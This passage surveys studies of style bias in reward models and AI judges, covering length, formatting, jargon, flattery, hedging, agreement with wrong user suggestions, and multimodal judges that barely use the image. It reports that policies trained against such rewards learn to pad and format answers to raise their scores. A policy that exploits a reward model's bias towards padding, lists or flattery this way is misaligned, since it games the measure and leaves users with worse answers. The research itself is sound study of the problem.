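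Two studies differ on whether people favour formatting as much as models do. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked a language model to make answers "more structured", and the reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. The human majority chose it about as often, and disagreed with the reward models on only 13% to 15% of pairs. In Soumik's study, two annotators compared Markdown with plain prose on 30 pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%, close to the human average.

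Soumik's figure for humans comes from only 60 judgements, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The questions may differ in how well they suit a list, and adding structure can also make an answer better organised. A strong preference for formatting is therefore not in itself a sign that a reward model has departed from human taste.

### Jargon, vagueness, flattery and hedging

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature such as jargon and then to remove it from the result. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of machine rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features and collected three human judgements per pair.

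Across all five features, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50% for each. The reward models favoured the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people did so in 20.9%. The models favoured the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs, also well above the human rate.

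Formatting may explain part of the preference for vague answers. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer about research on clarifying questions is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of short points with labels such as "Data Utilization". If many pairs differ in this way, some of the apparent preference for vagueness is a preference for lists.

The reward models chose the more flattering answer about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of individual pairs. The three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

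Some of the reward models' disagreement with people comes from noise in the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one split as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. Three annotators tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75%, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie. The actual rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. On individual pairs, the majority label for these two features is therefore barely more reliable than chance, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. Averages over many pairs are more trustworthy, so the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% for length is better evidence of bias than the 39.4% disagreement. The labels for vagueness were the most consistent, at 85.7%, but the researchers did that labeling themselves.

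Reward models also penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to factual, reasoning and maths questions. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average across the five models. A correct answer can reasonably lose some score for sounding unsure, but it should still beat a wrong answer. A wrong answer should score higher with the hedge than without it, yet Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of the maths questions. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on trivia questions with plausible wrong answers, where it favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

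Agreeing with the user differs from using flattering language because it can change what the answer claims. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly. Skywork-Qwen-8B favored the wrong suggestion in 24% of cases, AllenAI-Llama-8B in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

### The style of particular language models

People who use several AI systems often learn to recognise their writing. Fein and colleagues asked whether reward models favour the writing of particular systems too. They measured how typical a response is of a language model m by the probability that m assigns to its text:

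s_m = (log-probability of the response under m) / (number of bytes in the response).

A bland sentence is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median of the same quantity over nine other models. The difference is high when the response is more typical of model m than of the others. They computed this difference for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses, then correlated it with each reward model's scores.

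The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in size, but some were larger. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Text typical of Llama-2-7B scored lower with Skywork-Llama-8B, with a correlation of −0.21.

The results don't consistently show that reward models favour the language model they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B was built from Qwen3-0.6B, and its scores had a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style. For Skywork-Llama-8B and its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.19.

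Fein and colleagues describe these correlations as contamination of the reward, but the design cannot establish this because the responses differ in quality as well as style. Llama-2-7B is an old and fairly weak model, so text that resembles its output may simply be worse. Separating style from quality would require rewriting the same content in the style of each model.

### Where the biases come from

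The most direct cause is an imbalance in the training data. In the data sets Singhal and colleagues used, the longer response was chosen in 55.7% of pairs for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one response had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

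Shen and colleagues suggest that annotators prefer longer text, and treat length as a confounder, a variable linked to both a response's content and its label. They assume this without measuring it. Annotators in the later *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the shorter answer in about two-thirds of the pairs meant to differ only in length, which makes a preference for length itself look less likely. Longer responses may win in ordinary preference data largely because they tend to cover more. Length would then be a useful clue in that data, but a misleading one when the extra words are padding.

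Labels written by AI systems can strengthen a reward model's preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected responses in several data sets. Among human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of chosen responses contained bold type, against 4.5% of rejected ones. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. They conclude that GPT-4 prefers formatting more strongly than people do. However, the two data sets contain different responses, which could also affect the figures. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 language models with the same set of GPT-4 answers. If the better models also use more bold type, the gap between chosen and rejected responses will be wide even if the judge ignores formatting.

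The judge's instructions also seem to matter. For UltraFeedback, another data set labeled by GPT-4, the judge graded helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Lists appeared in 34.5% of chosen responses and 27.9% of rejected ones, almost the same ratio as in the human votes from Chatbot Arena (38.8% and 31.7%).

An imbalance of this size need not sound alarming, but the way people use reward models can turn a modest tendency into a rule. Suppose annotators pick the structured response 65.5% of the time and the data contain no other difference between the two. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when structure adds

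ln( 0.655 / 0.345 ) ≈ 0.64

points to the score. This model is perfectly calibrated, since a gap of 0.64 converts back to a probability of 65.5%. Yet it gives the structured response the higher score in every pair that is otherwise equal. Pairwise tests would record a preference of 100%, and best-of-N selection would choose the structured response every time. Part of the apparent exaggeration in the win rates therefore comes from reducing probabilities to verdicts, and would occur even if training had worked as intended.

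FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, shows how closely a model's scores can match its training data. For each feature, the table gives the percentage of chosen and of rejected responses that contained it in the model's 700,000 training pairs, along with the model's percentage win rate for that feature in the deletion test.

| Feature | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Win rate with the feature |
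|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40 | 1.74 | 95.5 |
| List | 14.99 | 10.77 | 68.5 |
| Link | 2.15 | 1.89 | 64.5 |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58 | 5.19 | 59.5 |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41 | 15.93 | 28.5 |
| Emoji | 0.49 | 0.61 | 15.0 |

For all six features, the model favours whatever was more common among the chosen responses. The same is not true of Zephyr-Beta, a chat model trained directly on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose probabilities can also serve as a reward. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, its biases match the direction of its training data for only two of the six features, though they call the biases consistent with the data. Exclamation marks, for example, were slightly less common in the chosen responses, yet Zephyr-Beta favoured the version with them 72% of the time.

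A small amount of data can bias a reward model towards particular formatting. In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type or lists from a preference data set, which left about 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these favoured lists in 51.0% of test pairs, close to neutral. They then added pairs that differed only in the use of a list, with the list version labelled as chosen. Adding 0.14%, or roughly 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88.0%. This is close to a worst case, because the added pairs differed only in formatting. In natural data, a response with a list usually differs in many other ways too.

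Reward models may also learn style first because it is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two responses' scores in each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which suggests the model learned little from them. The pairs with large gaps mostly fit the rule that longer is better, and when the model strongly favored the wrong response, that response was nearly always the longer one. A small group of easy pairs seems to have shaped the scores more than the difficult majority did.

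Unequal counts explain only part of the length bias, since balancing them doesn't always remove it. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, so the reward model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

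The length bias in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is also hard to explain. The relation between length and human labels was about the same in the sample of training data as in the controlled pairs, where people tended to choose the shorter answer. The reward models still tended to choose the longer one, so an imbalance in the labels doesn't explain the bias. It might come from the underlying language models or from other features that accompany length in the training data, but the study doesn't separate these possibilities.

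Training on style can also weaken a reward model's response to substance. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer in each pair labelled as the better one. They tested the model before and after on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice about health, money, law and other subjects. Before fine-tuning, the model scored the sound advice higher in every pair, by an average of 37.06 points. Afterwards, the average lead fell to 2.98 points, and the model scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of all pairs and 22.2% of the medical pairs.

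Much of the fall in the average lead is a change of scale, since the spread of the leads also shrank, from a standard deviation of 13.31 to 2.26. But a change of scale can't reverse a ranking, so the 9.5% is a real loss. Developers are unlikely to train a reward model on politeness alone, but the experiment shows that labels based purely on wording can damage judgements that have nothing to do with wording, even when none of the training examples is harmful.

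### What a policy learns from a biased reward model

Training pushes a policy towards the easiest way to raise its score, and adding a list is usually easier than finding a better argument. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B and four reward models. They had added bold type, lists or both to the training data of three reward models, while the fourth, the baseline, was trained on data with neither. The policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less so.

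All four policies used more bold type and more lists than the starting model, and their formatting followed the biases of their reward models. Even the policy trained with the baseline reward model moved in this direction, so deleting formatted examples from the training data was not enough to prevent the drift, perhaps because that reward model still had a slight bias toward bold type.

Formatting increased faster when the reward model scored new responses during training. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B that used less formatting and had the reward model score the same number of responses under each method. They trained one policy on 60,000 prompts in a single pass. They trained another on 20,000 prompts at a time, and it wrote new responses for the reward model to score after each round. The second policy used about as much formatting after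 its first round as the first did after all 60,000 prompts, and it used more with each further round. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm in which new responses are also scored throughout training, produced more formatting than the single pass too. With new responses to score, the reward model can reward one small increase in formatting and then the next.

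Length follows the same pattern. Shen and colleagues found that PPO with an ordinary reward model lengthened one policy's responses by about a third, but another's by only 2%. They also trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, with and without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The summaries averaged 51 in length with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the short ones 58% of the time. Without the penalty, training raised the policy's reward in a way that made its summaries worse.

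A stronger penalty slows this process, but most of the gain in reward still comes from length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of the penalty on WebGPT, responses grew only from 100 to 120 tokens, and the gain in reward fell from 0.82 to 0.20. Length accounted for about 85% of that smaller gain.

Newer reward models exert less of this pressure. Fein and colleagues used their five models to choose the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K problem, and the chosen answers were correct 62.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.8% after they removed the part of each model's internal representation that tracked length, so length bias seems to have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on these problems. However, they did not train any policies, and a policy that adapts to the reward model over thousands of updates can exploit a bias much further than a single choice among 64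 answers can.

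## Do models that judge answers about images, or spoken answers, show the same bias?

Models that judge speech or answers about images also tend to favour longer and more detailed answers. The evidence is thinner than for text, and most of it concerns prompted judges. Only Li and colleagues tested scalar reward models, and they measured whether those models use the image, not whether they favour a style. In the other studies, a few judges were trained specifically to judge, and the rest are general models that follow a prompt. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

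### Reward models that barely need the image

Li and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs about images, starting each time from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B. The sets were labelled in different ways. In VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V rated the responses. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the corrected versions are the preferred ones.

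The reward models correctly ranked an average of 91.4% of held-out pairs from the dataset they were trained on. When Li and colleagues removed the images from the test, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. They also trained and tested reward models without images, and these scored 1.2 points below those trained and tested with images.

A small loss would be harmless if the text showed which response was better for good reasons, such as one response contradicting itself. A model that had learned such reasons should also do well on preference pairs collected by other people. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on all three test sets.

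| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy falls from 91.4% on familiar data to 68.1% on new data. The model trained on POVID ranks every POVID pair correctly but does slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Training set size explains little of this drop. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, the model's accuracy on the other two sets fell by only half a point.

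To find out how much of the drop comes from text-only shortcuts, they used the model without images as a detector. It had learned from the same pairs, so whatever it had learned must lie in the wording. They let it rank a new test set and split the pairs into those it got right and those it got wrong. Shortcut-failure degradation is the difference in the full model's accuracy between the two groups:

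SFD = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where the text-only model is wrong.

Suppose the text-only model ranks 60 of 100 new pairs correctly, and the full model ranks 84% of those 60 correctly but only 44.5% of the other 40. The full model's overall accuracy is then 68.2%, and its degradation is 39.5 points, the difference between 84% and 44.5%. The measured degradation also averaged 39.5 points over the six combinations of training set and new test set, and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

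This number overstates the effect of shortcuts, because some pairs are hard for every model. Two reward models that share no shortcut could both rank easy pairs correctly 95% of the time and hard pairs 55% of the time. If half the pairs are easy, the second model will be right on 80% of the pairs that the first gets right and on 59% of the rest, a gap of 21 points. Mislabelled pairs would widen the gap, since both models would tend to be marked wrong on them. A fairer baseline would be the gap between two full models trained separately on the same data.

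Li and colleagues retrained the models with more weight on pairs that were difficult for the text-only model, and accuracy on new data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The size of this gain is better evidence that the shortcuts were harmful, since the retraining discouraged them.

### More than length

Length is an obvious candidate for the shortcut. The chosen response was the longer one in 67.8% of training pairs in RLHF-V and 59.8% in VLFeedback, but in only 31.5% in POVID, where the inserted errors made the rejected responses longer. A model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer longer responses would do badly on POVID.

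But length can't be the whole explanation. If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, a program that used only which response was longer could reach about 68% accuracy on RLHF-V, 60% on VLFeedback and at most 69% on POVID. The text-only models reached 85.5%, 85.4% and 99.5%. Li and colleagues also discarded test pairs until the chosen and rejected responses were comparable in length, and the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. They ran this check only on the text-only models, so it shows directly that the data contain other shortcuts but gives only indirect evidence that models with access to the image rely on them.

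The transfer results support the same conclusion. Longer responses usually win in RLHF-V, but the model trained on it still ranked 75.0% of the pairs correctly in POVID, where shorter responses usually win, so it can't have been relying mainly on length.

Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn from wording first because it is easier. An image contains a lot of detail, most of it irrelevant to the question, while the telling phrase may be a few words long. They tested this by letting the model divide each image into more pieces, which makes fine detail easier to pick up. Accuracy on new data rose for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from six pieces to twelve barely reduced the degradation. Their explanation may be right, but making fine detail easier to pick up doesn't solve the problem by itself.

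These experiments don't measure style bias as the tests for text do, because nobody rewrote a response while keeping its substance fixed. A text-only shortcut can also depend on substance. If rejected answers in a data set often mention objects that rarely appear in photographs, a model can learn to give lower scores to answers that mention them. That shortcut relies on which facts are likely, not on writing style. The experiments do show that a multimodal reward model can reach high accuracy on its own test set from the text alone, so style could have a large influence on the score.

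### Judges that favour detail over the image

Prompted judges make little use of the image too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) defines an image reliance score as a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it, and reports the score on two benchmarks of human-labelled response pairs. On the 7,756 pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was 66.5% accurate with the image and 65.5% without, for a score of 1.0. Its score was 3.2 on VL-RewardBench, which includes only pairs that smaller models got wrong. Across six judges and both benchmarks, scores ranged from −1.0 to 4.0.

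An image can influence many verdicts and still produce a low score, because the score counts net changes in accuracy. If the image corrects 200 verdicts and spoils 190 others, the score reflects a net gain of only 10. The score also depends on the benchmark, since a judge can't gain much from the image on pairs whose labels are easy to guess from the text.

Zou and colleagues attribute the neglect of the image to informativeness bias, where informativeness is how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park, but the photograph doesn't show the name. One answer says so, while the other gives a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image did not reveal the name.

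To measure the bias, they asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative. They didn't show it the image, and they told it to ignore correctness. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one. They measured length bias the same way, comparing length instead of informativeness.

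The table gives their results on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies and the sizes of the two groups, which make up 68% and 32% of the pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy when people chose the more detailed answer (%) | Accuracy when people chose the less detailed one (%) | Informativeness bias (points) | Length bias (points) | Pairs in which the judge chose the more detailed answer (%) |
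|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 | 79 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 | 74 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 | 66 |

When people preferred the less detailed answer, GPT-4o chose the same answer only about a quarter of the time. Its overall accuracy was still 66.5% because such pairs are in the minority. If people had preferred the less detailed answer in half the pairs, its accuracy would be about 56%. Always picking the more detailed answer would be 68% accurate on the original benchmark, slightly better than GPT-4o.

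### How much of the informativeness bias is real?

A judge can have a large measured informativeness bias even if it chooses the more detailed answer no more often than people do. Zou and colleagues write that an unbiased judge should have a bias close to zero, but this is true only of a judge that is almost always right. People chose the more detailed answer in 68% of pairs. A judge that also chose it in 68% of pairs, but picked those pairs at random, would be right on 68% of the pairs where people preferred the more detailed answer and 32% of the pairs where they preferred the less detailed one, so its measured bias would be 36 points. Phi-4-multimodal is close to this, with a bias of 29.5 points even though it chose the more detailed answer slightly less often than people did.

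The last column of the table is therefore a better guide. GPT-4o chose the more detailed answer in 82% of pairs, compared with 68% for people. This 14-point difference is large, but much smaller than a gap of 59 points.

The measure also treats the human labels as the truth, so the human annotators have zero bias by definition. A second group of annotators would disagree with the first on many close pairs and so would show some bias too. The labels also don't record why people preferred an answer. Zou and colleagues call preferences for the less detailed answer "correctness-driven", but a person might choose that answer because it is easier to read. A judge that disagreed would then have a different preference, and would not necessarily have missed an error.

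Zou and colleagues also corrected many of the human labels themselves before testing the judges. In one example, people had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a street to one that said there were too many to count. Zou and colleagues considered the second answer better because the street clearly had more than 27. They may well be right, but a correction like this moves a pair from the group where the detailed answer wins to the group where it loses, so the labels are not fully independent of the hypothesis being tested.

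Using GPT-4o to judge informativeness is a smaller concern. People who compared 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them. Random mistakes in these labels would mix the two groups and make the measured bias smaller. Only mistakes that match GPT-4o's own preferences could inflate the measured bias, and they would do so mainly when GPT-4o is the judge. The other judges show the bias too.

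Zou and colleagues checked whether the bias was simply a length bias, since detailed answers are usually longer. They had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its existing content, and kept the pairs whose answers then differed by no more than five words. The informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini. Length alone doesn't explain the preference for detail.

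The 44.6 points may overstate the remaining bias, though, because padded answers are repetitive and a judge can fairly mark them down for that. The padded answer is usually the less detailed one, so marking it down raises accuracy in the first group and lowers it in the second, which increases the measured bias.

Results for text suggest that detail matters more to GPT-4o than length does. In Soumik's test with expanded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral. On the natural pairs of MLLM-as-a-Judge, where longer answers usually contain more claims, it has a length bias of 32.9 points. The two studies use different measures and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, judges favor longer answers about images more because they accept extra claims without checking them than because they like extra words.

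Two further results support this explanation. When Zou and colleagues removed the image, the informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points, so the judges use the image to reject some false details. When the judges first corrected both answers against the image, GPT-4o's accuracy on the second group rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, so it could evidently detect many of the errors it had missed when only judging.

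### What happens when the image or the question is missing?

Zou and colleagues removed the image from whole benchmarks and compared accuracies, whereas *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) measures how individual scores change. A judge scores a response from 1 to 10, then scores the same response again after the researchers change the question or the image. Their benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of nine changes, and they tested 26 models. Four of these, two versions each of Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic, are vision-language models trained further as judges.

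Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The benchmark measures this with bias deviation. If y is the first score and y′ the second, then

bias deviation = average of max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1).

The deviation is the drop in score divided by the largest possible drop. If a score drops from 8 to 3, the deviation is 5/7, or 0.71. If it drops to 1, the lowest possible score, the deviation is 1, and if it stays at 8 or rises, the deviation is 0.

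The other four changes should make no difference. For these the benchmark uses bias conformity:

bias conformity = average of 1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

Here the best value is 1, which means the score did not change. A shift from 8 to 7 gives 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. Higher values are better on both measures, but a judge that gave every response the same score would have perfect conformity and zero deviation.

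| Change | Score should | Average of all judges | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle in place of the image | fall | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Question deleted | fall | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Question deleted and image blacked out | fall | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated question | fall | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated image | fall | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Description of the image added to the question | stay | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
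| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | stay | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered | stay | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Words from the question printed on the image | stay | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Nearly every judge lowers the score when the response answers a different question, but many fail to do so when the image is missing or wrong. In one example, the question asks for the sum of certain numbers along a spiral. GPT-5.1 gave the answer 10 out of 10 both with the image and with a black rectangle in its place, and its written feedback still described the numbers on the spiral when it was given only the rectangle.

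The models differ so much that an average is a poor guide to how any one of them will behave. Gemini 3 Pro almost always lowers the score when the image is black, and Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, has a deviation of 0.68. GPT-5.1, a strong model from the same period, has a deviation of 0.19. Training a model specifically to judge doesn't seem to help much. LLaVA-Critic-72B has a deviation of 0.15 with a black image and 0.25 with an unrelated one.

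Some of the low values have a reasonable explanation. A judge that receives an image and a sensible remark about it, but no question, can often guess the question, so a high score can make sense. When both the question and the image are missing, no score from 1 to 10 is really appropriate. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges and let them reply "N/A". GPT-5 mini answered "N/A" for 87% of the responses with neither question nor image, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so for 96%.

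The same option to decline made little difference when only the image was missing. GPT-5 mini declined 9% of those cases and Qwen 16%. In the cases GPT-5 mini did score, its deviation was 0.12, almost the same as before. Having to give a score explains much of the failure when everything is missing, but very little of the failure to notice a black image.

The changes that should be neutral produced smaller effects. An average conformity of 0.86 means a shift of about one point for a response that first scored 8, and some of that shift would occur if a judge scored the same input twice. Not all of these changes are neutral, because one of them mirrors the image, which reverses the correct answer to any question about left and right.

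None of the nine changes in MM-JudgeBias alters the response. One adds a description of the image to the question, so it doesn't test whether judges favor more detailed answers. The main results therefore show whether a judge checks an answer against its context, not how the answer's style affects its score.

### Padding the response itself

Lee and colleagues also tested verbosity separately by changing the responses themselves. They took 200 samples and padded each response with redundant or filler sentences that kept its meaning. The judge chose between the original and the padded version, once in each order so that a preference for the first or second position would cancel out. They define robustness as the share of choices that favour the concise original, so a judge with no preference would score 50%.

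They report this test for five judges. Padding affected the judges more than the order of the responses did, and some strongly favoured the padded version. This is the closest test in these studies to the controlled tests for text, and it indicates that at least some multimodal judges have an ordinary length bias. It doesn't show whether images strengthen or weaken that bias, because a judge can recognise filler without looking at the picture. Testing that would require giving judges the same padded responses to comparable questions with and without images.

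An early attempt to prevent length bias focused on the training data. In *PROMETHEUS-VISION*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first open-source vision-language model specialised for evaluation. It grades a response from 1 to 5 against a scoring guide and a model answer, and explains the grade. GPT-4V wrote 150,000 responses for training, 30,000 meant to deserve each grade. The researchers made sure that responses with higher grades were not longer, and they report that the data contain no length bias.

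Balancing answer lengths removes one reason for a judge to associate length with quality. The finished judge may still be biased, because it starts from a general vision-language model that may already have a length preference. Balancing lengths did not always remove the bias from text reward models.

Balancing length also leaves other shortcuts in place. In the later MM-JudgeBias tests, the larger version of Prometheus-Vision had a deviation of only 0.16 when the image was black and 0.17 when it was unrelated. The tests put it at a disadvantage because it had learned to grade on a five-point scale against a reference answer, while the benchmark uses a ten-point scale and supplies no reference answer. Even so, a judge that hardly lowers its score for an unrelated image is probably grading the text.

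### People also favour longer answers about images

Reward models learn from human choices, so their preference for longer answers might come from people. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected 30,000 Chatbot Arena votes on answers about images and applied the platform's style-control regression to them. This is evidence about human voters, not about reward models or judge models.

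Length had by far the largest weight of the features they counted. Over all votes its weight was 0.27, compared with 0.05 for bold type and slightly less than zero for lists and headings. The weight varied with the task:

| Type of request | Weight of length |
|---|---|
| Captioning (describing the image) | 0.46 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 |
| Humour | 0.30 |
| Reading text in the image | 0.25 |
| Diagrams | 0.20 |
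| Coding | 0.20 |
| Homework | 0.19 |
| Recognising objects, places or people | 0.17 |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a length advantage of one unit would give an otherwise equal model 61% of the votes for captions but only 55% for homework. This makes sense because a description of a picture can always include more, while extra words don't correct a wrong answer to a homework problem.

Style also affects how models rank. Chou and colleagues found that InternVL2, the best open model in their ranking at the time, ranked much higher for captioning than for most other tasks. They attribute this largely to style, particularly formatting, but length seems the likelier cause, since their own weights show that bold type, lists and headings had little influence on captioning votes.

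As with text, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of completeness. The votes alone don't show whether a longer caption won because it mentions the things in the picture that the voter cares about, or because the voter gave credit for details without checking them, the fault Zou and colleagues found in judges.

Either way, a reward model trained on such votes will learn to reward long captions, and it could apply the same preference to other tasks. If it learned one average weight for length, it would reward length too much on homework questions and too little on captions.

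### Spoken answers

The evidence for speech comes only from prompted judges. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that accept sound directly, including GPT-4o-Audio and several versions of Gemini Flash. It took text conversations that people had already voted on in Chatbot Arena and turned them into recordings with a speech synthesiser.

A test for length bias used pairs that people had rated as ties and in which one answer was at least five tokens longer than the other. A judge with no length bias should favour the longer and the shorter answer equally often. All the models favoured the longer one significantly more often (p < 0.01).

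Using tied answers holds quality roughly constant without rewriting anything, but the voters had read these answers, not listened to them. Listeners can't skim a long answer, so they might have preferred the shorter one in many of these pairs, in which case the judges' bias would be larger than the test suggests. On the other hand, voters may call a tie when two answers differ only a little, so the longer answer may still have been slightly more complete.

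The bias did little harm when Manakul and colleagues used the judges to rank whole systems. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. They explain that the bias mostly affects pairs of similar quality, and ties make up only about 20% of the data. They add that it didn't favour particular systems, so the errors largely cancelled out. Neither reason is very reassuring for training a policy with such a judge, since the candidates for one prompt are often close in quality.

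This test concerns the length of the words spoken, but spoken answers also differ in voice, speed, accent and tone. The same study suggests that judges are poor at detecting some of these differences. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-Audio identified the faster of two recordings 46.9% of the time and correctly judged whether two pronunciations of a word matched 46.0% of the time, both no better than guessing. People were right 77.8% and 69.5% of the time, respectively.

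These results don't rule out a bias towards a manner of speaking, because a judge that can't report which speaker is faster may still give one of them a higher score for their speed. Manakul and colleagues tested one change to the sound, adding white noise until it was almost as loud as the speech. GPT-4o-Audio's verdicts stayed the same in 73% to 93% of cases, depending on the original verdict. Adding noise tests whether the judge can still make out the words. To test for a bias towards a manner of speaking, researchers would record the same words in a slower, warmer or more confident voice and compare the scores.

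## What counts as style when the response is an image?

Whether a visual feature should affect an image's score depends on the prompt. People often ask an image generator for a style, such as an oil painting, a dim room or a blurred photograph. Colour and lighting are then part of the substance, and a reward model would be wrong to ignore them.

A few features are irrelevant to almost any request, such as a black border or a caption nobody asked for. If they raise the score, the reward model has made an error. Blur, sadness or a person's age matter when the prompt mentions or implies them, and the model is then wrong to favour a picture that contradicts the prompt. Prompts leave many other choices open, such as how vivid the colours should be in a picture of a cat. Preferences among these are a matter of taste, so a shift in score alone doesn't show an error.

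### How reward models score pictures

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a website where people typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. They used about 584,000 of these judgements to train PickScore. It has one encoder for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called a vector. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, times a learned constant T:

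s(prompt, image) = T × (text vector · image vector).

Both encoders come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Preference training then uses the Bradley–Terry probability and counts a tie as 50% for each image.

CLIP's score reflects how well a picture fits the text. After training on human preferences, that single score also reflects whatever else made people choose an image. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often ranked more attractive images higher than CLIP did, though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

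In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built this mixture into the task for HPSv2, another widely used reward model. They collected 798,090 choices from contractors who weighed visual appeal and fit with the prompt together. They also had ChatGPT remove many style words from the prompts, because 28.5% of those in their main source contained "artstation", the name of an art website. This corrected an imbalance, but it probably also left fewer examples from which a reward model could learn that a style can be part of the request.

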